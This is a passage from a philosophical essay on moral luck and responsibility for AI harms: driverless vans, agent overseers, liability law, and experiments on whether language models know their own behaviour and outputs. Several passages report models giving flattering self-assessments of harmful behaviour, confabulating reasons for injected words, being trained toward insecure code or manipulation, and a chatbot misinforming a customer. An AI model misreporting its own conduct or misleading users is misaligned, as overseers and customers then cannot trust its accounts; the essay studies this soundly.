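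The difficulty is greatest for users, who are the most obvious culprits according to the chapter. Suppose Paul and Rita own the same model of self-driving car, which has a much better safety record than human drivers. Each reads a newspaper on the way to work, as the instructions allow. Paul's car hits a cyclist and Rita's doesn't. Both chose the safer way to travel, and neither could have known how the trip would end. Paul's luck resembles Ben's, except that Ben had neglected his tyre. Unless Paul ignored a warning or took the car onto roads the manufacturer had excluded, it is hard to see why he would deserve punishment.

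The chapter concedes that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Whether this applies to Larch depends on how precisely one describes the accident. Everybody could foresee that a driverless van might hit a pedestrian, so on that description Oscar has a reason to ask the firm what precautions it took. If the description includes the mirror, which nobody foresaw, the firm has a good excuse.

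The chapter argues that even if there is a gap, it may not be a problem. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent a repetition, and Larch's engineers can fix the software even if no one deserves punishment. Another is to affirm that the victim mattered, which a funeral also does. The point about prevention seems right. But Oscar wouldn't learn from a funeral why the van didn't stop, and holding one wouldn't oblige anyone to tell him.

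In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) accepts that AI produces responsibility gaps but denies that they are new or that they threaten anything worth protecting. Part of her evidence is resultant luck. People already judge one another for outcomes they didn't control, so the practice of holding people responsible, which AI supposedly endangers, never depended very closely on control. She also thinks blame often does harm, and cites Bruce Waller's account of Toyota. Managers there once fired workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid small problems until they became big ones. According to Waller, quality improved after the company stopped blaming individuals and began to treat each reported mistake as useful information about the whole process.

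One company's history is weak evidence, but its lesson applies to the van firms. Maple's engineers are more likely to report that a van once failed to slow down beside a large shop window if they don't fear for their jobs. Oscar needs something else, because he isn't a colleague trying to improve the vans. A firm could learn everything possible from his wife's death without ever speaking to him.

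Huzeyfe Demirtas (2025), in *AI Responsibility Gap*, also holds that the gap is real but neither new nor a problem. John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that people should sometimes welcome a gap. Some choices are tragic because competing moral demands make every option bad. A doctor with two patients and one ventilator, for instance, may be haunted for years by her decision. Giving the choice to a machine could spare her that, but only if everyone accepts that she isn't responsible for what it decides.

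Susienka would reply that the hospital owes it to the patient who goes without a ventilator to have somebody bear the weight of that decision. Whichever of them is right, Danaher's argument doesn't apply to Larch. Delegating the driving to software didn't spare anyone there a painful decision about Nina, because nobody faced a tragic choice.

### Moral entanglement

Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that its developers have to take responsibility anyway. Goetze models this on how people take responsibility in everyday life. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, the parents should apologise, check that the cousin isn't hurt and help to clean up. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, would have misunderstood something about being parents.

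Goetze's explanation is moral entanglement, a relationship that exists when it is unclear where a person's own agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. Parents, for example, shape their children, but the children act for themselves. Similarly, developers choose the training data, tune the system and decide when training is complete, so their intentions are mixed into what it does later. When the system harms someone, the developers should do much of what a guilty person would have to do, such as apologising, explaining what happened, offering compensation and changing the system.

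This proposal is attractive because it relies on duties people already recognise, so nobody has to invent a special rule for AI. It also handles the two firms fairly well. Their engineers are equally entangled with the vans, and luck affects only what they have to do about it, because Larch's engineers have a death to respond to. Goetze would let developers take some credit for the good their systems do, like the owner of a dog that rescues a stranger. On that view, Maple's engineers could be proud of vans that deliver medicines on time, but it would make no sense for them to be proud that nobody carried a mirror.

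The weak point is how Goetze measures the strength of an entanglement. An entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to the person's identity, and only stronger entanglements oblige someone to take responsibility, while weaker ones just give them some reason to. Suppose two Larch engineers wrote the braking software together. One sees her work as central to who she is, while her colleague does it for the money. On this measure she may be obliged to apologise to Oscar when her colleague isn't, but Oscar's claim on them surely shouldn't depend on how they feel about their jobs. Goetze could look instead at what each engineer contributed and what their role required. But then personal identity would matter much less, and the theory would be close to one that the philosopher Maximilian Kiener defends.

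### Answerability without fault

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces too much responsibility, not too little. He proposes that a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. She needn't be at fault, so he calls this strict moral answerability. The lorry driver is answerable because everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents. He owes the child's family an answer, though he may only need to say that he took every care and couldn't have prevented the accident.

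Being answerable differs from strict liability, under which a person may have to pay, or even face punishment, however careful she was. An answerable person can use evidence of her care to show that she doesn't deserve blame.

Kiener builds his argument on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who planned to take her children to the beach but had a good reason not to go should take them tomorrow or make it up to them in another way. Likewise, the driver's reason for protecting pedestrians still applies after the accident. He can no longer save the child, so he should do the next best thing, and a central part of that is answering to the family. If he walked away, he would add disrespect to the harm. The family can demand to hear from him even if they already know he was careful. Kiener presents this as the best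 explanation of what people expect of the driver, not as a proof.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and that they have no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum, Kiener and colleagues reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that taking precautions beforehand is also a way of responding to those reasons. Although Larch's engineers had no chance to respond to Nina in particular, they could respond to the general reasons against running people over during two years of testing.

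Shoemaker's own theory also makes the objection weaker against Larch than against the lorry driver. He counts someone as answerable when it makes sense for her to look back at how she decided and change it to prevent similar harm. The lorry driver has nothing to change, but Larch now knows that it should test for mirrors. Most firms will also have something to change after their software kills someone in a way that nobody expected.

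On Kiener's account, people at Larch are answerable to Oscar for a death, while nobody at Maple is, because Maple's vans haven't killed anyone. So luck determines who owes an answer, but not who deserves blame, since the true answer will show that Larch was as careful as Maple. Zimmerman similarly said that Ben is responsible for more than Anna but no more to blame. This modest kind of moral luck seems easy to accept.

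The causal condition gives a less convincing result in another of Kiener's examples. A glitch in a user's settings makes an autonomous vehicle speed up and crash. If the glitch hadn't caused the crash, a malfunction in the developer's backup system would have. Kiener concludes that only the user is answerable, because the backup system didn't cause anything. But the victim's family would surely want the developer to explain why its backup system would have caused a crash too. Perhaps the user owes the family an answer for the death, while the developer owes everyone who shares the road an answer for the risk. If so, Maple also owes its own town an answer for risk.

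It is also unclear whom at Larch Oscar should ask. Engineers, testers, interface designers, safety consultants and executives all contributed, and all had some obligation to guard against accidents. Kiener denies that each additional responsible person reduces the responsibility of the others. Everyone who contributed is answerable, though some may have a stronger obligation to reply than others. But Oscar can't realistically question sixty people, and picking out two of them would be arbitrary and unfair.

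Some critics will still feel that nobody is to blame. Kiener challenges them to explain why they need someone to blame once a fair system of answering is in place, since blame may still be appropriate if the answers reveal a fault. That is hard to explain in Larch's case. Oscar may want someone to blame, but if everyone really was careful, no theory of responsibility should imply that anyone is to blame.

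### Taking responsibility by declaration

One of the sixty could make things easier for Oscar by volunteering to take the blame. In 2015 Champagne and Tonkens suggested a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons, in which a senior commander would agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons did.

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, objects that people can't make themselves blameworthy by announcing it, any more than they can make themselves worthy of hate. The commander's declaration can't make her blameworthy if she wasn't careless, and if she was, she is to blame even without it. Making her strictly liable to criminal punishment would avoid this problem, but it would be too harsh. Strict liability offences are mostly minor and carry little stigma, whereas the commander could be punished for a massacre she had no way of foreseeing.

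Kiener argues that people can make themselves answerable, and he compares this to making a promise. Someone who receives a promise gains control over another person's obligation, since she can insist on it or let it go. People who have been harmed similarly want somebody to owe them an explanation, and they want to decide for themselves whether to demand it. Only people involved in developing or using the system can meet this need, because an apology from a stranger would be pointless or even insulting.

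The 2022 paper assumes that nobody is answerable until someone makes the declaration, which is open to the objection that responsibility can't come from nothing. Kiener's later theory better explains what a declaration does. The people at Larch are already answerable, and whoever volunteers gives Oscar permission to direct his questions to her, so singling her out isn't unfair.

Suppose Stella, Larch's head of safety, tells Oscar that she will answer for the accident. He then has one person to ask, and she has no reason to complain when he does. Maple's head of safety could announce today that she will answer for any death its vans may cause. Both firms could have done this before Nina crossed the road, when there was no difference between them. A declaration made in advance therefore doesn't depend on luck, although whether anyone has to act on it may. It also gives the public the kind of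 commitment that Hawley thinks trust requires.

One problem is that nobody has to volunteer to answer for the harm. Kiener replies that volunteering may be a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else can do it, and that employers can make it a condition of certain jobs. This requirement is fair because answering for harm is a much lighter burden than punishment. But a declaration of responsibility is also easy to make, and Oscar should give Stella's no more weight than a chatbot's apology unless she or her firm faces consequences if she breaks her word.

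A firm could also choose the wrong person. If Stella can't see the test records or order changes to the vans, Oscar will get sympathy instead of an answer. Kiener suggests looking for someone who was close to the harm and whose contribution was important, which would usually exclude a press officer. Gogoshin also worries that taking responsibility is probably easier for the privileged. She is thinking of wrongdoers too poor or marginalised to make amends, but something similar may be true of companies. A rich firm can afford to look responsible after an accident that would ruin a small one, so looking responsible is a poor guide to which firm was more careful.

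### Overseers and moral luck

Some AI systems, known as agents, carry out long series of small actions with little supervision. A person who had to approve every step would lose most of the benefit of using one. Baum and colleagues therefore think an overseer should do much of her work before the agent acts, by writing down the aims and limits it must respect, the considerations it should weigh, and the circumstances in which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises her instructions. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent handle her correspondence. The agent might forward an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, or decline so many meetings that a student no longer gets any supervision.

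Baum and colleagues say that this arrangement redistributes moral luck without removing it. The overseer's luck now lies in whether her instructions happen to cover the situations that arise, rather than in whether the agent happens to act well on a particular occasion.

Suppose Tara and Umar each run a research group and write identical instructions for their AI agents with equal care. Neither thinks to mention former colleagues who have joined a rival laboratory. Tara's group has such a former colleague, and her agent sends him a confidential draft. On this account, Tara has to answer for the leak even if it wasn't her fault, because protecting confidential work is part of her role. If she couldn't reasonably have anticipated the problem, she has an excuse and deserves no blame. Umar has no leak to explain, even though he wrote the same instructions.

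At one point Baum and colleagues say that luck does affect whether an overseer's answer justifies her, excuses her or exposes her to blame. Taken literally, that concedes too much. They separate faulty instructions from reasonable ones that missed something, and that distinction should lead to the same verdict on Tara and Umar. What luck affects is whether anyone asks for the verdict. (It may also affect what Umar learns, because a leak would have shown him what was missing.)

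Sometimes the company that supplied the agent is answerable instead of the overseer, as it would be if Tara's instructions had covered former colleagues and the agent had ignored those instructions. In other cases both she and the company are answerable, and neither owes less because the other is also responsible. Baum and colleagues consider working out whom to ask first a manageable problem, since there are at least responsible parties to ask.

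They also admit that instructions and inspection records can satisfy a regulator even when nobody is really supervising the agent. Tara can fairly accept some bad luck as part of her job if she had the time and authority to do it properly. But an overseer who is responsible for hundreds of agents and can't read their records has no real chance to take the precautions that would make it reasonable to ask her to answer for the outcome. The people who gave her the job should then be the first to explain themselves.

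### Who the law makes pay

Courts can make someone pay without settling these disputes. A British Columbia tribunal did so in 2024 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It wrongly replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Air Canada refused to refund the difference and denied liability for what the chatbot had written. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

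The decision supports a version of Buechner's idea that a machine can stand in for an institution. Buechner thinks a broken ticket machine is a surrogate for nobody, but the tribunal held Air Canada responsible when its chatbot got something wrong, which is when a customer needs somebody to be responsible. However, the ruling depended on the airline being at fault for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Oscar couldn't prove the equivalent about Larch.

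California has ruled out a similar excuse by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously. They keep their other defences and can still present evidence about what was foreseeable and other people's fault. So Larch couldn't use the van's autonomy as a defence in a Californian court. But if Oscar sued for negligence, the firm could still argue that no reasonable tester would have thought of mirrors.

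The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive would help him more. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence when a defect causes death, injury or certain other kinds of damage. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts also consider the effects of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The directive applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

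If Larch had launched its vans under the new rules, Oscar would have a strong case, because people are entitled to expect a van to stop for a pedestrian. The firm could escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defence. It would probably fail here, because anyone could have discovered the flaw in an afternoon of testing with a mirror, and it doesn't matter whether a sensible tester would have looked for it.

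### Compensation and trust

Liability without fault handles the financial side of luck well. Suppose each firm has a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal accident in any year, and a death costs £5 million in damages. Each firm would then pay an average of £50,000 a year. If both buy insurance at that price, they pay the same amount, even though only Larch's van kills anyone.

It also rewards extra care. A firm that halved its risk by spending another £20,000 a year on testing would save £25,000 a year on its premium, provided the insurer noticed the improvement. Under a negligence rule, a firm that already took reasonable care would save nothing on damages by taking more.

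This gives the public a reason to rely on the vans, but trust also involves thinking that the firm owes the public safe driving. A firm might pay its premiums and regard deaths as an operating cost, like fuel. If it were careful only because carelessness was expensive, it would resemble Potter's sexist employer, who behaves well only while the law threatens him. This is one reason to agree with Goetze that strict liability "solves the wrong problem" as an answer to the responsibility gap. It settles who pays Oscar, but not how he should regard them or what else they might owe him, such as an explanation of why the van didn't stop.

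The law can do more than transfer money, however. The European directive's standard, the safety that people are entitled to expect, is close to what Walker means by a normative expectation. The directive also lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. Oscar could therefore get an explanation, but he would have to sue for it, and the firm might offer him a settlement before he learned anything.

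Companies can also answer for their systems outside a claim for damages. Suppose a parliamentary committee calls Larch's executives to testify about Nina's death. They can explain which hazards the firm tested for and why it didn't test for mirrors, and they can commit the firm to better tests, without conceding that anyone was at fault. This doesn't compensate Oscar, and it gives the public a reason to trust Larch only if somebody can check the explanation and the firm keeps its commitments.

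Liability without fault by itself provides compensation and a reason for reliance, but trust requires people who accept beforehand that they owe others safety and who will explain themselves if someone gets hurt, even through bad luck. Strict answerability describes that obligation better than liability does, although the threat of liability may make a reluctant firm honour it.

Maple also has obligations. Once news of Nina's death spreads, its engineers know that the vans have a flaw involving mirrors. If they leave the vans on the road without fixing it, a similar death in their town won't be mere bad luck. People there would have good reason to distrust the firm even if nobody ever crosses the road with a mirror.

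## Whether an AI system can know that it was the one who acted

When Oscar asks why the van didn't stop, Stella can tell him that her team never tested it with a mirror, and she knows that the team is hers. The van's software may hold a complete record of the accident, including which van was involved, but Buechner would deny that the software could know the record was about itself. His case against trusting a machine in its own right depends on that denial.

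### The shopper and the sugar

The philosopher John Perry tells a story in which he follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him he is making a mess. The trail gets thicker with each lap, but Perry never catches up with anyone. Finally he realises that he is the one spilling the sugar, and stops to straighten the bag in his own trolley.

John Perry believed all along that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, but he changed his behaviour only when he thought "I am making a mess". No description seems able to replace that thought. "John Perry is making a mess" wouldn't have stopped him if he had forgotten his own name. "The man in the green coat is making a mess" wouldn't have stopped him either if he had seen himself in a security mirror and taken the reflection for somebody else. He would still have needed to realise that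 he was that man.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, make the same point about machines by adapting a thought experiment of David Lewis's. Two robots, C3PO and R2D2, share a room, and each knows every objective fact about the room, including that R2D2 is beeping while C3PO talks. Neither robot can work out from those facts alone which one it is. C3PO could presumably find out by monitoring its own loudspeaker, but it would then be relying on something other than those facts.

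Saul Kripke claims that understanding "I" requires acquaintance with oneself, which could explain how people know that they were the ones who acted. Knowing the rule that "I" refers to whoever says it isn't enough. Someone who hears an old recording of his own voice saying "I need sugar" can apply the rule perfectly and still not realise that he is the speaker. Whether a machine could have this acquaintance depends on what it consists of, which is hard to say. If it is conscious experience, machines may well lack it, but a machine could have it if it is a source of information that only concerns one thing, as a person's sense of balance only concerns her own body.

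Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that first-person thoughts are special. They point out that people often fail to recognise one thing under two descriptions, even when neither contains "I". Suppose a customer wants to report the sugar to the manager, but walks past her because he knows her only as a neighbour. His mistake looks much like Perry's. Perry's defenders can reply that someone could correct the customer by telling him that his neighbour is the manager, whereas nobody can correct Perry without getting him to think "that's me". First-person thoughts do seem special in people for this reason. But the reply assumes the agent must work out whom its information is about before acting on it, and a machine might not have to.

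### Awareness of an action as one's own

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think this dispute explains why people hesitate to hold machines responsible. Philosophers usually require a responsible agent to control what she does, which on a popular view means she can detect and respond to reasons. They also require her to be aware of what she is doing, whether it is right or wrong, what it may lead to and what else she could do. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that a machine could meet all these requirements except, perhaps, awareness of what it is doing, because that requires being aware of the action as its own.

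Their example is Marta, who takes a substance that changes the colour of her nose if she has COVID-19. Bad light misleads her when she checks the mirror, and she goes out. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19". If she doesn't realise the neighbour means her, she isn't responsible for going out infected, even though she knows it would be wrong for anyone to do so.

The example works because Marta looked carefully. If she hadn't bothered to look, she would have been just as ignorant, but people would blame her. So responsibility seems to require that an agent could have recognised the action as her own, not that she did so at the time.

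Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller also don't examine closely enough what it takes to understand right and wrong. A system that labels actions correctly may not understand why the wrong ones are wrong. In reply to a similar objection, they say that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already hold intelligible conversations on almost any topic, but that shows only that it could talk about morality.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's conclusion depends on what explains first-person thought. Some philosophers explain it by appeal to conscious experience, and if they are right, nobody can yet tell whether a machine could have first-person thoughts. Others explain it by what it does. Sebastián traces its basic form to the way living things maintain themselves, and he and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do that. If Cappelen and Dever are right, the main reason for reluctance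 to treat machines as responsible no longer holds.

### The robot that finds its own leak

Suppose two identical cleaning robots are working in the supermarket, and a ceiling camera shows one of them leaking soap. Each robot turns left and then right, checks which robot in the picture made the same movements, and closes its own valve if that robot is leaking. The leaking robot has done roughly what Perry did when he straightened his bag.

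A line in the robot's database reading "me = Unit 7" wouldn't have been enough, since an engineer might have copied it into the wrong robot. The link that matters is between the robot in the picture and the motors that the software's commands move. Buechner would say that the software still doesn't understand "I", but that shouldn't matter to the supermarket if the robot finds its own leaks as reliably as a person would.

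The robot represents itself in a modest sense, but this gives no reason to think it is conscious, and it has not accepted responsibility for the soap. Perry could have realised that the sugar was his and quietly wheeled his trolley away. He would then have represented himself, and been conscious, without accepting responsibility for anything. Evidence that a machine can represent itself is therefore not evidence that it is conscious or that it accepts responsibility.

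### Describing one's own tendencies

Language models have no body to track, so researchers have tested whether they know facts about themselves. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in a particular way, without training them to describe that behavior, then asked them about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that models that had learned to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking.

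In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results by slightly adjusting a single layer of each model. A model trained to take risks described itself correctly in every test answer, and one trained to write insecure code did so in 85 per cent. Models trained to trick people into saying a secret word were correct in 56 or 66 per cent, depending on the word.

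The researchers could produce almost the same answers by adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. The patterns for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and using one in place of the other produced correct self-descriptions only 10 to 22 per cent of the time. That counts against a single self-model that keeps track of all the system's habits. (People can be patchy too. A man may know that he is reckless with money and have no idea that he is careless at work.)

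Training that makes a model favour risky options might simply make it favour the word "risk", which could also explain the risk result, since one of the questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" One way to check is to ask the same model about somebody else.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, built this kind of comparison into a much larger test, with nine sets of behavioural tests and models from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They measured, for example, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and how this varies between academic subjects. Then they asked the model to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

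| What the prediction was based on | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |

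The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance. But if models had special knowledge of themselves, their predictions should have been clearly worse when they were asked about AI agents in general, and they weren't. Asking a model about itself did make its answers more flattering. Given only a description of the situation, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

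After Blandfort and Pawar allowed for what the models had in common, a model's predictions from the exact questions still added a little information about its own behaviour. They also trained four models on records of each model's own conduct. This improved some predictions, but it also changed the conduct, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before the training.

Training had just given Betley's models one strong habit, which may be why they did better. Both kinds of experiment test knowledge of tendencies rather than of particular acts. Carl may badly underestimate how often he skips an inspection and still know that he skipped Anna's.

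### Recognising one's own words

The closest a language model can come to knowing that it skipped Anna's inspection is knowing that it wrote a particular text. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, think accountability depends on this, because nobody can take responsibility for a mistake they don't recognise as theirs. They had ten models write 100 texts each and then asked every model which of the 1,000 it had written. The models averaged 82 per cent accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72 per cent on texts of about 500, whereas always answering "not me" would have scored 90 per cent. When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10 to 11 per cent of the time, about the same as random guessing. For the longer texts, almost 98 per cent of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, though those models had written only 40 per cent of the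 texts.

Bai and colleagues overstate the importance of this failure. A manager may not recognise the style of an email she sent three years ago, but she can look in her sent folder and take responsibility for it. A model with access to reliable logs could also find out what it had written.

Models also respond differently to their own text even when they can't identify it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain a model is about the next word as it reads. Five models read answers that all five had written to the same 20 prompts, and each was least uncertain when reading its own. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such effect before it was trained to be an assistant. The effect seems to arise partly because a model's own words surprise it less, which could happen without the model recognizing that it wrote them.

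The models could also report when someone had inserted words into their answers, but through a separate mechanism. So a model may detect that a text is its own without using that information when someone asks who wrote it.

Other researchers have found better explicit recognition than Bai and colleagues did. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes one such study. The researchers could also make a small Llama model claim or disclaim texts by adjusting its internal activity, so a model may say "I wrote that" because someone has tampered with it.

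### Tampering with a model's "thoughts"

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether a model could detect tampering with its internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as bread, and added it while the model was doing something else. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it had noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections might just have made the model more likely to answer yes, so he also tried them with unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the number of yes answers didn't go up.

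Another of his experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can know that it acted. He asked a model to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but he replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to claim the word as its own and make up a reason for saying it. Injecting the concept after the false answer didn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to check traces of what it was about to say, rather than only judging whether the word fits. This is good evidence that some models can distinguish what they did from what somebody did to them, although Lindsey could fool them by altering the traces.

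Critics have concentrated on the first experiment. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models were only noticing that something was odd. They added trials in which nothing was injected and the prompt instead told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had done well on Lindsey's version often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a third answer, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested, which might have done better.

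Another, more general objection is that a system can detect tampering without representing itself. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever internal activity passed a certain level might detect tampering very well, but it would have no more self-representation than a smoke alarm.

Other researchers' results are mixed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can notice an injection but can't reliably identify it, and tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that a general shift in a model's outputs can fully explain its success on yes-or-no questions. But in the same experiments, a small Llama model identified the disturbed sentence out of ten far more often than chance, provided the researchers intervened in its early layers.

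In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that whether a Qwen model reported injected concepts depended heavily on the prompt. It reported only 0.3 per cent of injections by default, but 39.9 per cent after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. Its answers then carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would take about 3.2 bits, so the model was picking up only some of the content.

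Together, these experiments make it likely that some models have usable information about their own states. It is still unclear whether any model represents those states as its own. The experiments don't bear on consciousness, which Lindsey explicitly sets aside. A model's report that the word "bread" was an accident is also different from accepting or refusing responsibility for it.

### Knowing that an answer is probably wrong

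Buechner also claims that a language model can't know that it has hallucinated, or made something up. Most of the relevant evidence in Lindsey's review is older. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that the probabilities larger models assign to their answers are reasonably well calibrated if the questions have the right format. When a calibrated model assigns a probability of 80 per cent to each of 100 answers, for example, about 80 of them are correct. Other researchers trained GPT-3 to express calibrated uncertainty in words.

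A warning of this kind could have helped Jake Moffatt. If Air Canada's chatbot had assigned a low probability to its answer about bereavement fares, it could have sent him to a member of staff. To do so, it would have needed the information that the answer was probably false, which doesn't refer to the chatbot. Buechner could accept this and still insist that the chatbot couldn't know that *it* had made the answer up, but Moffatt needed to know only that the answer was unreliable.

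Buechner's claim is stronger when the model is confident. If a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 100 answers a 95 per cent probability of being right, about 5 will still be wrong, and it can't tell which ones it hallucinated. People can't tell which of their own confident answers are wrong either, so this doesn't show that machines lack a self.

### What would change anyone's mind?

Singh and colleagues describe what would persuade them that a model monitors itself. The model would have to report something about its internal state that nobody could work out from the text alone, and there would have to be evidence from inside the model of a distinct process that represents that state. This demand is realistic because researchers can observe everything that happens inside a model whose parameters they have. Conversely, people who think models know themselves should become less confident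 if more capable models still predict their own behaviour no better than that of AI systems in general.

Buechner would be harder to persuade. He allows that a system could print all the right sentences without understanding "I", so no output could count against his view. He would presumably have to change his mind if someone produced a convincing theory of the self and a program satisfied it. Until then, readers can't use his claim to predict what machines will get wrong, which is a serious weakness in a claim about whom it is rational to trust.

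None of these experiments tests whether a system accepts responsibility. A better test would let a system hide a mistake that only it knew about, in a task it would fail if it admitted the mistake. A system that regularly reported such mistakes and repaired the damage would be doing much of what people want from someone who accepts responsibility. On Enoch's view, it would still lack the power to take on an obligation. The test also wouldn't show whether the system was conscious.

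### Which copy acted?

Suppose an airline runs one language model in 500 conversations at once. All 500 copies share the same weights, the numbers set in training, and one copy gives a grieving customer the wrong fare rule. If someone asks the model the next day whether it was the one that did this, the right answer isn't clear.

If an AI system makes a mistake in one of 500 customer conversations, whether it can know that it was the one who acted depends on what "it" refers to. If "it" refers to the weights, it can, because a single agent held all 500 conversations, like a driver who has one accident in 500 trips. If "it" refers to the copy in a particular conversation, it can't, because the copy that made the mistake stopped running when the customer logged off. On this second reading, 500 agents held the conversations, and 499 of them had the good circumstantial luck not to face the question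 that led to the mistake. Whether luck separates one agent from another therefore depends on how one counts agents.

"It" could also refer to the character the model plays. Asvin G. and Lindsey had several models write as pirates, and each was still least uncertain when reading the words it had written as a pirate. But Llama was even less uncertain when it both wrote and read as its usual assistant. So what a model responds to as its own seems to depend partly on its weights and partly on the character it plays.

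Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller discuss identity only briefly. They say it matters when we want to punish someone for what an earlier person did, but not for whether the earlier person was to blame. They can't think of any identity problem specific to machines. Copies seem to pose one, since no human has ever held 500 conversations at once. Their point about blame still helps, because it means a copy could in principle have been responsible for its answer even if it stopped running a second later, though nobody could then ask it to explain itself.

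The best choice depends on why someone is asking. An engineer who wants to keep the mistake from happening again should look at the weights, because any copy might repeat it. To find out why it happened this time, she needs the log of that conversation and the airline's instructions to the model. The customer who wants a refund should go to the airline.

The difference between "I did it" and "someone just like me did it" matters a great deal for a person. Williams's driver feels agent-regret because he was at the wheel, and an equally careful driver in another town has no reason to feel it. The difference matters much less for copies of a model. If one copy gives a wrong answer because of a flaw in the weights, the others have the same flaw, and it can be corrected without any of them knowing which one gave the answer.

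## What a good or bad outcome shows about a system

Suppose two copies of the airline's model give two customers the same wrong fare rule. One customer loses money because of it, and the other decides not to fly. Only the first is likely to complain, though both copies have the same flaw. How much that complaint should change anyone's opinion of the model depends on whether luck can affect what an agent deserves, and on how much a result shows about how a system works.

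### Is moral luck real?

In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor argue that results can't affect how much blame someone deserves. In their example, Arnold and Brian both drive home drunk and run a red light, but only Brian hits and kills a pedestrian. Enoch and Marmor accept that Brian's drive turned out worse. But an earthquake that kills thousands is also worse than one that kills a few, and no one is to blame for that bad luck.

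Enoch and Marmor argue that people are responsible for their actions only under some descriptions, so the fact that Brian performed a killing and Arnold didn't does not by itself show that Brian is responsible for more. If Brian's victim had been about to discover a cure for AIDS, Brian would have prevented the cure, but few of us would hold him responsible for millions of deaths. Insisting that he is responsible for his driving under the description "a killing" just assumes that moral luck exists.

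Enoch and Marmor explain the harsher treatment of Brian by separating how much blame he deserves from how others should react to him. A court may have reasons other than desert, such as deterrence, to punish him more. They assume the control principle without trying to prove it, so their argument works best against people who think cases like Brian's refute it.

Zimmerman reaches the same verdict on the drivers by distinguishing the scope of responsibility from its degree, but he takes the denial of moral luck much further. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, George shoots Henry for insulting him. Georg would have shot Henrik for the same reason, but he is deaf and didn't hear the insults. Zimmerman thinks Georg is as blameworthy as George, even though Georg isn't responsible for having done anything.

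Norvin Richards has a simpler explanation of why results seem to matter. We rarely know exactly how careless a driver was or how determined a would-be murderer was, and the outcome is some evidence of it. Enoch and Marmor make the same point when they describe an accident as prima facie evidence of recklessness. If we knew everything about how Arnold and Brian drove, we would learn nothing more from the pedestrian's death about what either man deserves. Judith Jarvis Thomson reports that she feels no extra indignation at a negligent driver who kills someone once she has heard how luck came into it, though not everyone shares her reaction.

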